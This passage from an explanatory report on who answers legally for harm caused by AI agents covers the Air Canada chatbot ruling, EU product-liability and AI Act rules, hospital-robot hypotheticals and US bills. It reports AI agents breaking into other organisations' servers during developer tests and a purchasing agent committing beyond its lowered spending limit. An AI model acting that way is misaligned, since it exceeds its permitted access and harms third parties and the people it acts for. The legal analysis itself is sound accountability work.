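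The number of reports also depends on how hard a developer looks. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records. Anthropic told the same Australian inquiry that it had found no incidents involving Australian government websites. This could mean that Claude is better behaved, that Anthropic ran fewer tests with internet access, or that it searched fewer records. To compare the two companies, the inquiry would need to know how many runs each had searched, what the agents in those runs could reach, and how often each search missed a break-in planted as a check.

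## Court rulings, statutes and contracts on who answers for harm

A court or tribunal must decide each claim on the evidence before it, even if the records are poor, so someone harmed by a software agent does not have to prove how often such agents fail. The best-known chatbot ruling so far came from a dispute over an airline fare.

### A wrong answer about a fare

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the lower fare within a week, and argued with the airline by email until February. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words",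 but the airline did not refund the difference.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims tribunal. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Dickinson Wright, attributes the separate-entity theory to the airline, but the theory is the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's unexplained argument.

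Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved each of these. It considered the chatbot part of the airline's website, so it made no difference whether the wrong information came from the chatbot or an ordinary page. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

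The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Damages calculated from the itemised fares would be 670.88, because the ruling contains two addition errors of ten dollars each.

Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision a milestone, but an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Law professor Steve Hedley (2024), in a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Both assessments are fair. The ruling does not bind other courts, and its reasoning takes only a few paragraphs, but a higher court would probably not let a company deny responsibility for its own website.

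The case was easy because Air Canada controlled the chatbot, the linked page and the fare rule, and because there was only one false statement and one loss. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked or who had built it, and the airline did not tell it. If the hospital's chatbot gave a visitor the wrong ward, the same reasoning would probably make the hospital answerable. It would not help the hospital recover the money from a supplier, and it would be little help in deciding who answers for an injury to which several machines contributed, though none did anything wrong.

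### Two robots that kept to their specifications

Suppose the cart and the cabinet stop for each other outside the resuscitation room, and the team reaches a patient four minutes late. The patient survives with brain damage, which medical experts agree the delay caused. Both robots stopped for an obstacle, as their specifications required. The patient's lawyer can claim in three main ways.

Under **fault liability**, the lawyer has to show that somebody was careless. A maker can meet its specification and still be careless, because the specification may be inadequate. If the cart's maker knew that the hospital ran another company's robots, a court could ask why the cart had no rule for meeting one. The case against the hospital is stronger, since it owed the patient a duty of care, chose to combine the two fleets and could have tested them together. But if the hospital ran sensible trials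 and this blockage never occurred, the court may find that nobody was careless, and the patient would get no compensation under fault liability.

Under **product liability**, the lawyer has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Defective broadly means less safe than people are entitled to expect. Each maker will reply that a robot that stops for obstacles is what people expect. The claim then depends on whether the court considers the cart alone or as hospitals use it, among other robots.

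**Vicarious liability** makes one person answer for another's wrong, usually an employer for an employee's. If a hospital engineer carelessly skipped the joint trial, the hospital would have to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. The doctrine generally doesn't cover independent contractors, such as the cloud company, and it doesn't cover the robots, because a machine cannot commit a legal wrong. The tribunal in Moffatt did not need the doctrine, because it treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own. American law is similar. According to Dickinson Wright, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent.

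The word "agent" can mislead because in law it usually means a person or company that acts for another. A software agent is normally not an agent in this sense.

### Product liability in Europe after 9 December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, deals with several of the difficulties in the hospital case. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones. If the hospital bought its carts in 2025 and its cabinets in 2027, the patient's lawyer would have to apply two sets of rules to the same blockage.

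Software counts as a product under the new directive, whether it runs on a robot or is supplied through the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A digital service can also count as a component if a product needs it to perform one of its functions, as the robots need the route planner. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the product's maker had control over its inclusion.

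Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider, among other circumstances, the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products likely to be used with it, including through interconnection. This provision is the most useful one for the patient, because a cart that fails when used with another company's cabinet may be defective even if it works perfectly alone. The court must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so the maker of a lift like the one Matthias imagined could not escape liability just by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings.

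It is less clear who made the combined fleet. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, so a lawyer could argue that the hospital manufactured a robot delivery system. The hospital would answer that it bought several products and put them in the same building. Courts have not yet decided such a case under the new rules.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer, except for defects in parts the modification did not affect. If a contractor replaced the cart's navigation software without the maker's involvement, the contractor would be liable for defects in the new software. The original maker stays liable for defects in updates it supplies or authorises, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety when these are within its control.

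Patients rarely have the technical records, so the directive also changes the rules of evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
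- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. This may help claimants most in countries such as Germany, whose courts normally require more than a bare probability. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

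The disclosure rule applies to evidence the defendant holds. If the cart's maker has the cart's log, the cabinet's maker has the cabinet's and the cloud company has the only record of when the planner's messages left, the patient may have to sue several companies to reconstruct what happened that evening. If nobody kept a record connecting the three systems, there is none to disclose. The claim might still succeed under the presumption for excessive difficulty, but what happened would remain unknown.

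Defendants liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the whole sum from any of them without waiting while the companies argue about degrees of responsibility or Shapley values. Suppose a court awards €900,000 against both robot makers and the cart's maker is bankrupt. The cabinet's maker has to pay all €900,000 and try to recover a share from the cart's maker. Under a rule of equal shares, the patient would have received only €450,000.

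The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Moffatt's claim would have failed under it. It leaves fault liability to national law. The European Commission proposed a companion directive on fault in AI cases in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

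### Duties before anyone is hurt

The EU's AI Act, unlike compensation rules, gives companies duties that apply before any harm occurs. These duties depend on a company's position in the supply chain. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market, while a "deployer" uses one professionally. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

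A hospital takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. In the hospital, such an agreement could have obliged the planner's supplier to explain how the planner handles late messages.

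Most of this is not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation. Suppliers of new general-purpose models have had to give information to the companies that build on them since August 2025.

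The delay also affects the patient's claim. The Act does not provide for damages, but breaking a mandatory safety requirement can trigger the directive's presumption of defect. A patient injured in early 2027 could not rely on a breach of duties that would not yet have applied. A chatbot that orders linen may never be classed as high-risk, even if one of its orders puts a cart in the wrong corridor.

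In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of meeting its obligations. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when it gives a proper warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over, is harder to create under this law because Parliament has settled in advance what the driver does not have to answer for. The government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

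Naming one responsible entity works well when one system drives one vehicle. If robotaxis from two companies block each other at a junction, a different entity answers for each car, and both cars may have driven correctly. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce risk, and their job would include examining both cars together, but a hospital has no equivalent role unless it creates one.

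### An American bill about hacking

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Dickinson Wright argues that existing law already covers them and that courts have consistently held "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". The cases it cites support this less strongly than it claims. Moffatt is a Canadian case, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Mobley v. Workday* let claims proceed without deciding who should win. In Garcia, a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims against a chatbot company. In Mobley, a court in California allowed a claim that a supplier of hiring software was acting as the employer's agent.

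Existing law is harder to apply to hacking by agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims who have lost at least $5,000 sue someone who intentionally accessed a computer without permission. A developer whose agents break into another company's servers during a test, as happened in 2026, can argue that it did not intend the break-in. Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits against OpenAI over its agents' conduct or its products' safety. One, by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, relies on California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. In the other, Florida's attorney general has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

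Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would do three main things:

1. Apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
2. Make developers liable, in both civil and criminal law, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
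3. Let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop such conduct.

The bill as summarised sets different standards for developers and operators. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that Hawley had earlier promised liability for companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion" and users who deploy them recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a risk. The summary's terms for developers, "reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards", are closer to negligence, so the bill would be tougher on them than Hawley's description suggested. For operators, the summary applies recklessness to what the agent causes. Because the law does not recognise a program as having a state of mind, a court would have to decide whether the operator must have been reckless.

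The bill had not become law by late 2026. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it as a proposal, along with Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a House bill on the same subject. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the senators may have to reintroduce theirs.

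Their prospects would then be mixed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is a majority, but at least 11 votes short of the 67 needed in a full Senate to override a veto. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, so some Republicans besides Hawley would have to support the bill.

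Even if Congress passes the bill, it would not help the patient in the corridor, because it concerns hacking, and two robots stopping for each other is not hacking.

### What a contract can and cannot move

Companies often agree in advance who will bear a loss. Dickinson Wright reports that the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest agent builders make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. How much responsibility the customer has accepted also depends on the contract's other clauses, such as any promise by the provider to cover particular claims, any limit on damages, and any exception for the provider's own negligence. A hospital's lawyer should therefore read the whole agreement rather than rely on a summary.

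Suppose a hospital has to pay a patient £900,000 after its chatbot and planner together sent a robot to the wrong place. The chatbot's provider accepts some fault, but the contract limits its liability to the year's fees of £60,000. The hospital bears at least £840,000 unless it can recover money from another supplier. If the contract made the hospital "solely responsible", with no exceptions, it might bear the full amount.

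The patient never signed this contract, so it cannot take away the patient's own claim against the provider. The EU directive also forbids companies to exclude or limit their liability to injured people by contract, and English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Companies have more freedom in contracts with each other, and the directive even allows a manufacturer to waive its right to recover money from a very small software firm that supplied a component. Contract terms therefore mostly decide which company ultimately pays, and a hospital with little bargaining power may end up agreeing to pay for faults it cannot see or repair.

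A contract can also bind a company even if none of its staff approved it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can form a contract that no human has reviewed. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller may already be shipping the goods when the buyer finds out. Reid and colleagues suggest a final check of the agent's authority before it commits, and a cooling-off period.

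### Who is in a position to act

A duty is of little use if the person who holds it cannot act on the problem. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | In the hospital | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The hospital's own planner, worker and checker | The hospital |
| Several organisations share a framework | The wholesaler's ordering agent, under agreed rules | Each organisation for its own agents; the framework for what passes between them |
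| Open environment | A visitor's personal assistant, from an unknown source | The hospital for its own agents only; the rest needs collective action |

In the first tier, the hospital can change any instruction or switch everything off. Buying an agent from a supplier doesn't by itself move the hospital out of this tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying one agent. Moffatt also belongs in this tier, because the airline could have corrected the chatbot at any time.

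In the second tier, two organisations can interpret the same message differently and each be right according to its own records. Reid and colleagues describe an order for 18 units of coffee with the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent is ordering 18 bags for 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates for 3 July. Both used the agreed form correctly. The framework, which may be a joint agreement or a marketplace's rules, can define the terms and specify whose reading prevails in a dispute.

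It can also prevent what Reid and colleagues call a broken attribution chain, in which nobody can link one organisation's records to another's. They propose a shared way of identifying agents, a log that shows any tampering, and a digital signature from each organisation on the record of its own agents' actions. The signature stops the organisation from later producing a different record, which would be valuable to a patient whose lawyer has logs from three companies. It does not prove that the record is true.

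Nobody has the authority to impose any of this in an open environment. The hospital can refuse to deal with unidentified agents, or limit what its own agents may do for them. If it deals with one and is harmed, it may not be able to find out whom to sue. Public authorities could fill part of this gap. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to act in their users' best interests, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. It is separate from the similarly named Hawley–Murphy bill. A registry could connect a harmful agent to a company, but only if that agent is registered.

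The tiers describe who can prevent a failure, but that party isn't always the one that has to pay for it. A hospital can be liable to a patient for an injury that began with the wholesaler's agent, even though the hospital cannot inspect that agent. A hospital in this position has good reason to insist on access to logs or to refuse the connection.

### Tracing choices through a system's life

Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, thinks courts can find responsible people without settling what kind of thing an AI system is. His 2026 proposal, described in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*, follows human choices through five layers of a system's life. Applied to the blood that the hospital's agents ordered for the evening instead of the morning, they might look like this:

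| Layer | A choice that could matter |
|---|---|
| Objective | The developer rewarded finished orders more than requests for clarification |
| Training and alignment | The training rarely showed a model asking what an unclear time meant |
| Deployment | The hospital let the planner book without confirming the time |
| User's instructions | The nurse typed "by six" |
| Care after deployment | Staff had reported two earlier mistakes, and nobody acted on them |

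At each layer, Hilbert would ask whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility, so being in the table does not by itself make anyone liable. The nurse's message contributed, but it would be hard to call it a fault, because a hurried nurse at midnight is using the system as anyone would expect. Ignoring two reports of the same mistake looks much worse. Hilbert does not expect the method to produce exact percentages. He argues that a developer can answer for a known kind of failure even if it could not predict the particular output.

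In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers of AI models. This position is closer to Hilbert's than it sounds, because Hilbert also names four gaps. Several companies' contributions may be impossible to separate, the evidence may be inside an opaque system, later changes may alter the system's behaviour, and lawsuits take years while the system keeps running. Hilbert thinks legal principles can organise the inquiry, but he doesn't claim that today's institutions can carry it out.

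For the first gap, he draws on Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one polluter may have to pay the whole bill when nobody can divide the harm. For the second, he proposes that when a foreseeable harm occurs, companies should have to show they took adequate care. The new EU directive already has similar provisions in its joint liability and its presumptions. A European patient may therefore face smaller gaps than an American one, though no court has yet tested how much smaller.

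Hilbert's method suits the blood order better than the corridor because the blood order involves one system with one history. In the corridor, the cart and the cabinet each have five layers of their own, and every choice in those layers may have been sensible. The hospital's decision to run them together without a rule for what to do when they met mattered more. An investigator can find that decision, but only by looking at how the two systems interact. The claim that gaps remain is strongest in an open environment, where there may be no such decision to find because nobody chose to bring the two agents together.

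### Paying the victim and preventing the next injury

A legal system can compensate someone without finding out what went wrong. The tribunal awarded Moffatt money 15 months after the flights, but it did not find out why the chatbot gave the wrong rule or order the airline to correct it. Before the ruling, the airline had told Moffatt by email that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

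Some schemes deliberately separate compensating the victim from finding the cause. America's vaccine compensation programme, which Hilbert mentions as a possible model, can pay through a settlement without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This spares the victim a long technical dispute, but if the insurer decides that recovery is not worth the expense, nobody may investigate the cause. A hospital that adopts such a scheme for its robots would need a separate inquiry, with access to every supplier's logs and no power to award damages.

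Liability is also supposed to prevent harm by making carelessness expensive. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley predicted that AI companies would train their models more carefully if they had to pay for the damage. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Chris Painter, the president of METR, wanted companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work, so that others could learn from them. The two aims can conflict, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to disclose as little as possible. Disclosure rules in court only partly solve this, because they help one claimant after an injury, and a confidentiality order may keep the evidence secret.

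Dividing liability can weaken the incentive as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the corridor has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an injury that costs €900,000. Over five years the expected cost is 0.01 × 900,000 × 5 = €45,000. Assume for simplicity that a joint trial of the two robots would cost €20,000 and be certain to reveal the problem. If the hospital bore the whole loss, it would save money by paying for the trial. If the hospital and the two makers each expected to pay a third, each would face an expected cost of €15,000, which is less than the cost of the trial, so none of them would save money by paying for it alone.

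The three parties together would still be €25,000 better off with the trial. The hospital could require the makers to pay a share of the trial's cost as a condition of purchase, which would bring each party's bill to about €6,700. It would have to do this before signing the contracts, while the makers still want the sale.
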